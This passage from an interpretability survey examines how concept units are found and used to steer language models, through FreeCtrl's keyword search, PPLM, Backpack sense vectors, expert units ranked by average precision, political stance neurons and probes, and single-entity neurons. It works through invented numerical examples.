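In a simplified example, the stream has two numbers and normalisation only rescales it to length 1. One prompt produces (3, 4), another produces (−4, 3), and the added vector is (1, 0).

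| Weight | First prompt, after normalisation | Second prompt, after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 5 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.32, 0.95) |
| 50 | (1.00, 0.08) | (1.00, 0.07) |

At a weight of 1, the two prompts still lead to very different results, but at 50 the results are nearly indistinguishable and both are close to the added vector. Adding the vector (0, 1) or a random vector would have had the same effect.

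In a real model, the later layers also react to the addition. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that this doesn't change the outcome. Each later layer receives a normalised input, so its output can't grow without limit, while the added vector u v can. At very large strengths, the token scores converge to LN(v) multiplied by the output matrix, whatever the prompt. The proof covers any nonzero vector added at every token position. In experiments on eleven models, including three sizes of GPT-2 but not GPT-2 medium, the loss on ordinary web text levelled off at large strengths, as expected if the predictions no longer depend on the text.

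A random vector with a high enough weight would also produce a stable ranking of tokens, and the ranking would be the same for every prompt. So neither property distinguishes vectors that represent a concept from those that don't.

The limit, LN(v) multiplied by the output matrix, is also the version of vocabulary projection that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, and it takes one matrix multiplication per vector. The closer a weight of 50 comes to the limit, the more nearly FreeCtrl's search reproduces this static projection, and the less it gains from the extra computation of running the whole model. How close it comes will differ between vectors, because it depends on the length of the value vector compared with the rest of the stream and on how many later layers can respond to it. Comparing the search's ranking with the projection's would show what the search adds, but Feng and colleagues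 don't report this comparison.

The entries in layer 0 are therefore uncertain whether or not 50 is close to the limit for them. If it is, they depend on a projection from the layer where projections are least reliable. If it isn't, they depend on how later layers react to an input far outside their normal range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the tokens that dominate under strong steering were less often related to the intended concept when they steered an early layer. They used directions computed from example texts, not value vectors, so their finding is a reason for caution about "republic" at (0, 2991) but doesn't show that the entry is wrong.

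### What a search at 50 can miss

Even where the ranking at a weight of 50 is meaningful, it may differ from the ranking at the weights that matter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed, first in a simplified model and then in experiments, that most tokens related to a concept become more likely as steering gets stronger, then peak and decline. Only a few keep rising, and these end up with most of the probability.

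Suppose a value vector has static scores of 1 for "vote", 0.8 for "election" and 0 for "rain", and that before the change the three words have scores of 0, 1 and 4. Leaving normalisation out, the probabilities are:

| Weight | vote | election | rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% |

At a weight of 5, this vector strongly promotes "election". At 50, "vote" takes nearly all the probability, so a search for "election" would probably miss the vector. Normalisation weakens this effect in a real model because it stops the scores from growing indefinitely, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues still found the rise and fall in probability in the models they tested.

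FreeCtrl uses much smaller weights to generate text than to search for vectors. The search tests each vector alone at a weight of 50. During generation, FreeCtrl uses thousands of vectors together, and when it controls one attribute, its formula keeps the weight below 1.5 for topics and below 0.3 for sentiment. Together, these vectors may still change the residual stream a lot, but the search didn't measure their combined effect or the effect of a single vector at a weight of 1.

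Some methods keep a search closer to ordinary operation. TokenChange measures changes in score rather than final probabilities, which separates words that the unit promotes from words that were already likely. For their steering test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each unit so that the next-token distribution shifted by a set amount, whereas using a strength of 50 for every value vector pushes a long vector much harder than a short one.

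Searching with an extreme steering weight can show which words a vector promotes most. Under very strong steering in middle and late layers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found relevant words among the most likely tokens, such as "algebra" and "geometric" for a maths direction. But the search is a poor guide to how strongly the vector promotes those words in a real sentence, or to whether it does so after every prompt.

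### Steering with a word list but no positions

A word list can also be used to steer a model without locating any units. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) did this with GPT-2 medium in *Plug and Play Language Models*, using word lists for seven topics from an educational website. Their method is known as PPLM, and the 35 prompts in Feng and colleagues' analysis come from the same work. PPLM's politics list has fewer than 50 words. It includes "government", "republic", "state" and "politics", which are also in FreeCtrl's table. It does not include "election", but it does include "brief", "direct" and "order", which are common in text on any subject.

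At each step, PPLM adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the listed words and takes the logarithm:

score = log(p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ))

PPLM then computes the gradient of this score with respect to the keys and values that attention has stored for earlier tokens. The gradient gives the direction of change that raises the score fastest. These activations depend on the text, unlike the fixed key and value vectors of a feed-forward layer. PPLM shifts them in 3 to 10 small steps before picking the next token, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictions.

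Human judges found that 11.1% of plain GPT-2's passages were on the intended topic, compared with 46.9% with the gradient updates. When Dathathri and colleagues also generated several passages and kept the best, the figure was 51.7%. In a separate comparison, raising the listed words' probabilities in the output without changing the activations gave 35.7%. They also noticed that the updates made related words outside the list more likely. In one science passage, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

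PPLM changes the stored activations of every layer and computes new changes for each token, so it doesn't produce a fixed list of positions. Its ability to steer GPT-2 towards politics with a list of political words is therefore no evidence that the model has politics units. Support for FreeCtrl's list has to come from tests of the vectors on it.

### Building the word vectors in

The opposite approach is to design a model whose vectors are linked to words from the start. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, trained models that give every word in the vocabulary 16 "sense vectors". For "science", one of them promotes "fiction", another "replication" and another "religion". Each vector captures a different way the word helps to predict other words, rather than a dictionary sense.

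To predict the next token, a Backpack adds up the sense vectors of all the words in the text so far. A transformer decides how much each one counts:

o = Σ α c

Here c is a sense vector, α is its weight in the current context and o is the sum that goes to the output matrix. The score of a token w is e_w · o, the sum of all the terms α (e_w · c). Each sense vector therefore contributes exactly its static score e_w · c multiplied by α. No later layers alter this contribution, and because α is never negative, a sense vector can't reverse its effect as a gated neuron can. For value vectors in GPT-2, the same calculation is only an approximation.

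For topic control, Hewitt and colleagues scored all of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors against a list of one to three words, such as "sports" or "arts, culture". At the strongest setting, they multiplied the weights of the top 20% by 3.3 and those of the next 20% by 3, then reduced these factors as the topic appeared in the text. They adjusted a large number of vectors even though these units were built for the purpose. Their method multiplies weights the model has already computed, so a sense vector has no effect unless its word is in the text, whereas FreeCtrl adds its vectors whatever the text is about.

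They compared this with PPLM on an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters, using 17 topics and an automatic topic classifier. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

| Model and setting | On topic | Tokens from the word list | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, unchanged | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strongest control | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |
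| Transformer, unchanged | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| Transformer with PPLM, similar control | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |

At a similar level of control, the Backpack's text stayed much closer to human writing and relied less on repeating the listed words. Still, at a medium setting, one sample for the topic of fashion consisted mostly of the word "fashion".

The Backpack approach requires a different model architecture. The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, matches the loss of a 124-million-parameter transformer and takes about 1.4 times as long to run. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether the design works at larger scales. It also cannot be used to find sense vectors in GPT-2 or any other model already trained without them.

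## How are concept units found from example texts?

The keyword search starts from the words that a value vector promotes. Researchers can also start from the text that a neuron responds to. They run a model on texts with and without a concept, record the activations, and rank the neurons by how well their activations distinguish the two groups.

### The sentiment neuron

In a well-known early example from before GPT-2, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The network reads text in order and keeps a running summary of 4,096 numbers, called units, which it updates after every byte. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the final summary, and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a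 threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all the units together. Fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote produced positive or negative reviews, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences.

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the researchers noticed the sentiment unit because their classifier used surprisingly few units. They had trained it with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and pushes most of them to zero. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) explains that this penalty favours a few specialised neurons, while an L2 penalty tends to spread the weight over a group. A classifier trained with an L1 penalty might therefore settle on one unit even if others carry much the same information.

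Units other than the sentiment neuron also carry sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87% on a set of short film reviews and from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random neurons each, and most of these were more accurate than one using the sentiment neuron alone. This shows that sentiment is spread over many units. It doesn't contradict the steering result, because they removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, not from the network that writes the reviews.

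### From labelled sentences to a ranking

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, extended the idea to transformers and to any concept with enough examples. They define a concept by a set of sentences, each labelled 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. They took the sentences from OneSec, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in which one word per sentence is labelled with its dictionary sense. They used 100 to 1,000 positive sentences per concept and a similar range of negative ones, drawn at random from the sentences labelled for other words.

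The researchers run the model on every sentence and record each unit's highest output across the tokens, a step called max-pooling. If a unit's outputs on a four-token sentence are 0.2, 3.1, 2.4 and 0.1, its response to the sentence is 3.1. This makes long and short sentences comparable, but it also means a single word can determine a unit's response to a whole sentence.

The next step treats each unit as a classifier and scores it by average precision (AP). Sort the sentences by the unit's response, from highest to lowest. At each positive sentence, work out the precision, which is the share of sentences down to that point that are positive. With N positive sentences, the score is the average of these values:

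AP = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here are two invented neurons and six sentences, three of them about sports:

| Sentence | Sports? | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The striker scored twice. | yes | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| She won the final set. | yes | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| The coach praised his team. | yes | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| The coach to Leeds left at noon. | no | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| The senate voted late. | no | 0.5 | 1.1 |
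| The bread was still warm. | no | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For neuron A, the sports sentences come first, second and fourth. The precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the AP is 0.92. For neuron B, they come second, third and fifth. The precisions are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, so the AP is 0.59. If the sports sentences came first, second and third, the AP would be 1.

With large samples, a neuron that responds at random gets an AP about equal to the share of positive sentences, so an AP of 0.5 is about chance in a balanced set but well above chance in a set with few positives. AP is also high only for neurons that activate more strongly on positive sentences. A neuron that is inactive on every sports sentence and active on all others separates the two groups perfectly, yet it gets the lowest possible AP for sports. Such neurons are plausible, since the sentiment neuron had the opposite sign when Donnelly and Roegiest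 retrained the network.

Suau and colleagues call the top-ranked units expert units. The term is unrelated to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts. The candidate units are the outputs of four linear layers in each transformer block, two of them in attention, which gives 414,720 units in GPT-2 large and 221,184 in GPT-2 medium. Four in nine of these are feed-forward neurons. In an earlier version of the work, *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), Suau and colleagues found that the layer with these neurons detected about 3.5 times as many concepts as the next best type of layer in GPT-2 large.

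### Fixing the top units at their typical values

To steer the model, Suau and colleagues fix the k highest-ranked units at their average response to the positive sentences, regardless of the input. They write this as do(c, k) for a concept c. Neuron A's responses to the three sports sentences average 2.3, so the intervention would hold it at 2.3. Because the responses are max-pooled, the intervention holds each unit at a level it normally reaches only on the token that activates it most in a sentence. Still, the unit does reach this level on real text, unlike FreeCtrl's search weight of 50.

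It isn't obvious that forcing a detector to be active should make a model write about what it detects. Suau and colleagues base their case on a formula for text x that contains concept c:

p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) × p(x)

The first factor, p(c | x), is high for text that contains the concept, and the second, p(x), is high for fluent text. PPLM calculates the first factor outside the model, from its word list. Suau and colleagues propose that the model already contains this factor in its expert units. A language model predicts each word from the preceding text, including its own output, so football words become more likely once a text is about football. Holding the football units at fixed values should therefore make the model continue as if the preceding text were about football. Raising k strengthens the first factor, but at some point the second drops sharply and the text stops making sense.

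The samples for "bird" in GPT-2 large follow this pattern. Given the prompt "Once upon a time", the unmodified model wrote about a friend who taught English. When the researchers fixed 40 units, it wrote about treasures and a horse. House sparrows appeared at 60 units and "chicken-like air wings" at 80. At 200 units, or 0.048% of the total, the text degenerated into "bird bird bird". The usable range in this example is therefore narrow, from about 60 units to somewhere below 200.

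The units for two senses of "lead" produced different texts. With 50 units for a lead in a race, the model wrote about starting at the front and a podium. With 100 units for the metal, it wrote about nickel, zinc and copper, in rather broken English. Neither sample contains the word "lead", so the units did more than promote the keyword. But these are single samples, and Suau and colleagues don't give a success rate over many concepts.

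### Gender parity with fifteen units

To measure the effect on pronouns, the researchers gave GPT-2 medium 1,037 openings, such as "The nurse said that" and "The warrior desired that", with 100 continuations at each strength. Getting the model to write "she" or "her" as often as "he" or "his" took a median of 15 units for "woman", or 0.0067% of those analysed, and about 4 units for "man". Occupations with a stronger initial bias needed more units.

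The text also stayed more natural than with two other methods. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here the original GPT, predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Method | Median perplexity at parity, "woman" | Median perplexity at parity, "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM | 288.2 | 262.5 |

FUDGE uses a second network to predict whether a topic will come up and adjusts the output probabilities to match. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FUDGE and PPLM because both were given a one-word list, "woman" or "man". Suau and colleagues expect that better lists could improve both methods' results. Balancing two pronouns is also a much smaller change than turning a neutral prompt into a passage about politics, so although fifteen units were enough for the first, the second may need more.

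Ranking units by AP worked fairly well. For "The nurse said that", fixing the top 30 units for "man" made "he" more likely than fixing 30 random units or any lower-ranked group of 30 tested did. But the probability of "he" rose again for the units ranked 121 to 150, so AP misses some units that are good for steering.

Steering failed for other concepts, such as one sense of "work". The best unit for that sense had an AP of only 0.85, compared with more than 0.99 for "smoke" and "gold". Fixing 40 units produced odd text that barely mentioned work, and fixing 100 produced mostly the word "work". A low top AP may therefore be a useful warning before steering is tried. Setting expert units to zero also failed to remove a concept. The units can help produce the concept without being necessary for it, perhaps because other units carry the same information, as with sentiment.

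### Do expert units detect a concept or a word?

In most of these experiments, only the positive sentences contain a particular word. A neuron that just detects the token "bird" would therefore get a nearly perfect AP for the concept of a bird.

The 2020 version of the work includes a stricter test, in which the negative sentences contain the same word with another meaning. In GPT-2 large, 202 of 1,344 concepts had a unit with an AP of at least 0.997 when the negatives lacked the word, but only 10 of 297 had a unit that reached even 0.985 in the stricter test. Concepts in the easier test were mostly detected in early layers, where Geva and colleagues had found neurons that respond to a shared last word. Those in the stricter test had few detectors in the first blocks. Many of the best-scoring units therefore probably detect particular words.

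The wider set of good detectors does reflect meaning. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept in RoBERTa, a model that processes text but isn't designed to generate it. The units for "chair" as a seat overlapped strongly with those for "table", "bed" and "cup", while the units for "chair" as a professor's post overlapped with those for "fellow" and "director".

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, examined such overlaps for everyday concepts, an approach they later named ExpertLens. They had a language model write the example sentences, and first checked on GPT-2 whether the choice of sentences mattered. Across eight random samples, the sets of expert neurons for a concept had an overlap of about 0.8 (the number of neurons shared by two sets divided by the number found in either). The sets are fairly stable, though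 a noticeable minority of neurons depends on the sample.

They then studied Pythia, a family of open models, using 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences per concept. For 1,000 pairs of words, they compared the overlap between the two words' sets of experts with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The rank correlation was 0.70 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.79 in the largest (12 billion), compared with 0.84 for agreement between people. When they compared the models' vectors for the two words instead, the correlation was at most 0.25, but those vectors came from single words without context, which is a weak baseline. The final paper, *ExpertLens* (2026), also compares expert neurons with sentence vectors and sparse-autoencoder features, and the expert neurons do better than both.

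The match with human ratings was best when experts were defined loosely, as neurons with an AP of at least 0.5. Chance in this set is about 0.29, so many of these neurons are only moderately good detectors. They are also far from exclusive to one concept. In the largest model, 76% of the neurons that were experts for all four of golf, racing, gymnastics and swimming were also experts for "sport". When the category didn't match the four concepts, the figure was 9% to 13%. A general sports neuron suits topic control better than a neuron for golf alone, but Fedzechkina and colleagues didn't activate the neurons they found, so they didn't test whether such a neuron can steer the model.

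### Searching for sports in two ways

Suppose somebody wants sports units in GPT-2 medium. Four invented neurons show where a keyword search and an example search would give different results:

| Active on | Promotes | Keyword search | Example search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match reports | "team", "league" | selects it | selects it |
| Match reports | Digits, for the score | misses it | selects it |
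| Lists of vehicles | "coach", "bus" | selects it | misses it |
| Surnames | Past-tense verbs | misses it | may select it |

The second neuron does detect sports, but raising its coefficient would directly promote digits. It might still help with steering if later layers use its output to identify text about sports, though a keyword search at a weight of 50 could miss this effect.

The two methods also tend to find units in different layers. Most of the positions that Feng and colleagues list are in the upper half of GPT-2 medium, whereas the most accurate expert units tend to be in early layers, both in the models that Suau and colleagues tested and in Pythia. A list of units that promote sports-related output and a list of units that detect sports-related text would therefore probably have limited overlap.

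The number of concepts determines which search takes less compute. FreeCtrl's keyword search takes 98,304 runs of GPT-2 medium but then covers the whole vocabulary. The example search by Suau and colleagues needed about 1,500 runs per concept, or 37 seconds on one graphics processor including the AP calculation. At that rate, FreeCtrl's 13 attributes would take about 19,500 runs, a fifth of the keyword search's total, and the two searches would take the same number of runs at around 66 concepts. The example search compares better in larger models, because a keyword search has more vectors to test and each run takes more compute. Fedzechkina and colleagues' example search took 136 seconds per concept in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Plain vocabulary projection takes less compute than either search. Keywords also need less preparation than labelled sentences because a website can supply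 the list, although a language model can now write the sentences.

Labelled example sentences work better than keyword searches for words with two senses. A keyword search for "coach" finds both the trainer and the bus. Labelled sentences can separate the two senses if some of the negative examples are about buses. With random negatives, a neuron that responds to "coach" in any sense would still look like a sports neuron.

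In the example search, a neuron can also score well by responding to anything else that differs between the two groups. Sports reports contain many surnames, numbers and past-tense verbs, so if the negatives are recipes, neurons for any of these will look like sports neurons. Election reports would be better negatives because they share most of those features. Wilam's comparison of real loops with the bare word "for" follows the same logic. Negatives can also contain the concept by accident, as when a sentence about cats mentions dogs. This may be why Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the selected neurons became less stable at high AP thresholds when there were more negative sentences.

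Both searches evaluate units one at a time. Suppose one neuron responds to contests, including elections, and another to physical effort, including building work. Neither is a good sports detector, but text that activates both is probably about sports. Sajjad and colleagues describe this failure to detect groups as a general limit of ranking neurons by their activations. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) instead looks for small groups of neurons that are active together and links each group to the texts that activate it. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered the output better than a direction computed by subtracting average activations without the concept from those with it. Some combinations of neurons recurred in groups for related concepts, much as the sports experts in Pythia did.

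## What has been found for politics and for named people and places?

Researchers who look for "politics" in a model may mean the topic or the stance. Any text about an election has a political topic, but only a text that favours one side has a political stance. FreeCtrl's politics vectors are about topic, since Feng and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to write about government and elections, not to favour a party. Most research on newer models is about stance.

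Finding neurons for political topics and finding neurons for political stances require different searches. Suppose one neuron has a coefficient of 3 on every essay about taxes, and another has a coefficient of 3 only on essays that argue for tax cuts. Comparing right-leaning essays with left-leaning ones finds the second neuron but misses the first, because its coefficient is the same on both sides. A list of stance neurons can therefore leave out neurons that would help a model write about politics.

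### Left- and right-leaning copies of a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A model fine-tuned on right-leaning answers about race also moves to the right on the economy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the neurons that cause this spillover.

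One study used about 6,000 questions on six topics (crime, economy, gender, immigration, race and science). Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic, the study fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. It repeated this for four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B.

Both copies in a pair then processed the same text, and the researchers compared each neuron's coefficient in the two copies, token by token. They call the result the activation difference score:

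S = √( Σ (m_right − m_left)² / T )

T is the number of tokens in the responses. Differences of 1, −1 and 2 on three tokens would give a score of √(6/3), or about 1.4. Squaring removes the sign, so the score doesn't show which copy uses the neuron more.

For each of the six topics, Zhang and colleagues kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They call the neurons that appear in all six sets "general" political neurons, and these make up about 4.35% of all neurons. The rest of each set, about 0.65% of all neurons, are "topic-specific". About 87% of the neurons in each set are therefore in all six, whereas six random sets of that size would have almost no neurons in common.

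A shared political stance would explain this overlap, but so would the scoring method, which uses raw coefficients and doesn't adjust for how much a neuron normally varies. A neuron whose coefficient often reaches 40 can shift by 2 after any fine-tuning far more easily than one whose coefficient never exceeds 1. Neurons with large coefficients could therefore end up in all six sets whatever the training data was about. One could check this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on cheerful film reviews and another on gloomy ones, then counting how many of the same neurons the score selects, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

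Zhang and colleagues describe their "topic-specific" neurons as unique to individual topics, but their formula removes only the neurons that appear in all six topics' sets. A neuron selected for crime, race, immigration, gender and the economy, but not for science, therefore counts as topic-specific for five topics. The paper doesn't report how many neurons appear in only one topic's set.

### Patching and freezing the political neurons

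To test whether the neurons affect stance, the researchers recorded the neurons' coefficients in a right-leaning copy of the model and wrote them into the original model while it answered questions. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as left- or right-leaning. The average of these labels gives a stance score from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). Before this change, the models mostly leaned left. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, scored −0.78 on both race and the economy and −0.21 on science.

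Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while patching the neurons specific to one topic moved answers mainly on that topic and only slightly on the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small shifts on other topics come from overlap between topics in the dataset, but they could also come from neurons that several topics share under the loose definition.

These results are stronger evidence than the overlap because they come from an intervention. But the patched coefficients depend on all of the right-leaning copy's computation before those neurons, so the neurons can pass on a stance that may have formed elsewhere in the network. The general set is also large, with roughly 20,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

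Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on right-leaning answers again, this time blocking any change to the output weights of the general neurons. They call this method InhibitFT. As a control, they did the same with randomly selected neurons. They measured spillover as the typical change in stance score on the five topics that were not in the training data. Averaging their results over the six training topics gives these figures:

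| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction with general neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |

The paper reports that freezing the general neurons reduced spillover by an average of 20%. This figure appears to be a drop of about 0.2 points on the stance scale, which is between a third and two fifths of the original spillover. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drop is 0.15 points, not the 0.2 that the paper gives. Freezing random neurons did not help, so the choice of neurons matters. The models still adopted the new stance on the topic they were trained on.

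The effect of freezing the general neurons varied a lot between topics. When Llama-3.1-8B was learning right-leaning answers about crime, freezing them cut spillover from 0.85 to 0.43. For science, spillover fell only from 0.55 to 0.51.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the selection threshold from 5% to 25%, the crime spillover in Llama-3.1-8B went back up to 0.70, even though the larger frozen set includes every neuron in the smaller one. This is hard to explain if spillover comes simply from changes to general neurons. Zhang and colleagues think the larger threshold separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. Another possibility is that, with so many value vectors fixed, fine-tuning changes other parts of the model, such as attention, where the changes may affect every topic.

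### A political direction in attention heads

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) looked for political stance in the attention layers. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in different information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total.

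Kim and colleagues asked three models for a statement by each of 552 US politicians and recorded the output of every attention head just before the statement began. For each head, they then trained a linear probe, a simple model that multiplies each number in the head's output by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists compute this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

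For politicians left out of the probe's training data, predictions from the best head in Llama-2 had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the real scores. Shuffling the scores between politicians reduced the best result to about 0.15. More flexible probes did barely better than linear ones, which supports the idea that the model represents ideology along a straight line from liberal to conservative. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8, and averaging the predictions of the best 32 gave 0.87. The information is spread over many heads, though some carry it more clearly than others.

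The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets. When the models were asked to write as Fox News, CNN or one of 398 other outlets, the probes' predictions correlated with published ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. A probe that had learned only the voting records of individual politicians would not have predicted these ratings.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and added a control in which the prompt asked the model to spell the politician's name backwards instead of making a political statement. The best heads still predicted ideology, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 in three models, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. Much of what the probes detect is therefore knowledge about a named person, which is available even when the task is unrelated to politics.

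The probes also seem to detect something broader. Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament. These predicted ideology less accurately (0.42 to 0.67), but largely the same heads ranked highest. The head rankings for the two parliaments correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 with each other, but only at 0.48 to 0.62 with the ranking for the spelling task.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets from members of Congress instead of prompting with names. A probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified the tweets as Republican or Democratic. Tam measured how often the probe ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, with 50% as chance. This rate was 53% to 70% in layers 0 to 4, passed 92% by layer 14 and then stayed high.

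### Do the neurons and the directions fit together?

Zhang and colleagues found most of their political neurons in the topmost layers, while Kim and colleagues found their best attention heads in the middle layers. These results may be compatible, since middle heads could gather evidence about stance and late neurons could turn it into wording, but neither team tested this.

The location where a probe works best is weak evidence of where a model computes something, because information added by earlier layers stays in the residual stream. A late head can therefore carry a stance that an earlier head computed. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), the best head for telling political views apart in Llama-3.1-8B was in layer 30 of 32, but heads in layers 11 and 13 were also more than 80% accurate.

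Kim and colleagues also added each probe's direction to the output of its head while the model wrote about issues such as abortion and gun control. The strength and sign of the change correlated at 0.61 with the slant of the resulting text in Llama-2, and at just under 0.4 in the other two models. The effect grew as they changed more heads, up to 96. Changes worked in the early to middle layers but did almost nothing from the middle to the last layers. Zhang and colleagues did shift stance through neurons near the top, but they replaced thousands of coefficients with values from a model trained to have that stance.

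Removing the partisan direction at layer 18 did not make Llama's text neutral in Tam's experiment. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", while other completions still leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions or reappear in later layers. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar idea and learns separate vectors for several dimensions of political opinion. A single direction may also work for some tasks and not others. Nourji reports that Tianyi Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2025), found that a liberal–conservative direction carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating how people vote.

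None of this work provides evidence for a single politics neuron. Zhang and colleagues' neurons and Kim and colleagues' attention heads are both large groups, and intervening on them leaves much of the model's political stance unchanged or shifts it only on average. The experiments also compare political texts with one another, so they don't show whether the same units would distinguish politics from other topics, such as sports.

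### One neuron for Barack Obama

There is evidence that a single neuron can matter a great deal for named people and places. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for "entity cells", feed-forward neurons tied to one named thing, such as a person or place. They used 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions.

To find the cell for Donald Trump, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's coefficient at the last token of the name. They standardised each coefficient by subtracting the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts and dividing by its standard deviation there. With z for the standardised coefficient, the stability score is

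S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell. A high score requires the neuron to respond strongly and to do so equally across prompts about the same entity. Here are three invented neurons and two prompts:

| Neuron | z on first prompt | z on second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 121 |
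| B | 20 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 33 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 186 |

Neuron B has the strongest average response but varies too much. Neuron C ranks first despite its weak response because its two values happen to be almost the same. Such coincidences would be rare with many prompts, but Yona and colleagues used only two per entity, which they list as a limitation.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. Cells that ranked high by chance, like neuron C, would probably be more scattered, so this is a sign that the method found something real. However, the score may favour early layers. In the first layers, attention has mixed little of the preceding text, such as "the origin of" or "the role of", into the name's last token, so coefficients there should vary less between prompts. Such a bias can't be the whole explanation, because the same score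 gave broader and deeper distributions in four models from other families.

The score also doesn't check whether a neuron responds to other entities. The evidence that the cells are specific comes from interventions.

### Suppressing and activating a cell

Yona and colleagues first multiplied a cell's coefficient by negative numbers, down to −3, and asked the model for facts about the entity. For the Obama cell, (2, 10941), a normalised measure of recall fell from 1.0 to 0.12 for facts about Obama but stayed at 0.996 for facts about Trump. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required recall of the matching entity to drop substantially while the model otherwise kept working.

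Multiplying the coefficient by −3 is a harsher test than setting it to zero, because it subtracts the value vector from the stream and may actively push the model away from Obama. A cell that passes this test selectively affects recall, but recall might still have worked if the coefficient had only been set to zero.

The pass rate also differed by kind of entity. It was 56 of 82 for places, 45 of 64 for a mixed group of mostly films and other titles, and 26 of 48 for people. People had the lowest pass rate of the large groups, even though they are the usual example of this kind of neuron.

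In the second test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and tried to restore the answer by activating the cell. They first set the activations at X to an average over many entities, then changed the cell's single coefficient. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

There were 262 questions for the 131 cells that passed the suppression test, and the model answered 109 of them correctly when given the name. Activating the right cell recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. Using the average vector alone and activating a different entity's cell each recovered 1.8%. Activating several cells instead of one hardly helped, since one cell was enough for 41 of 79 entities and several were enough for 42.

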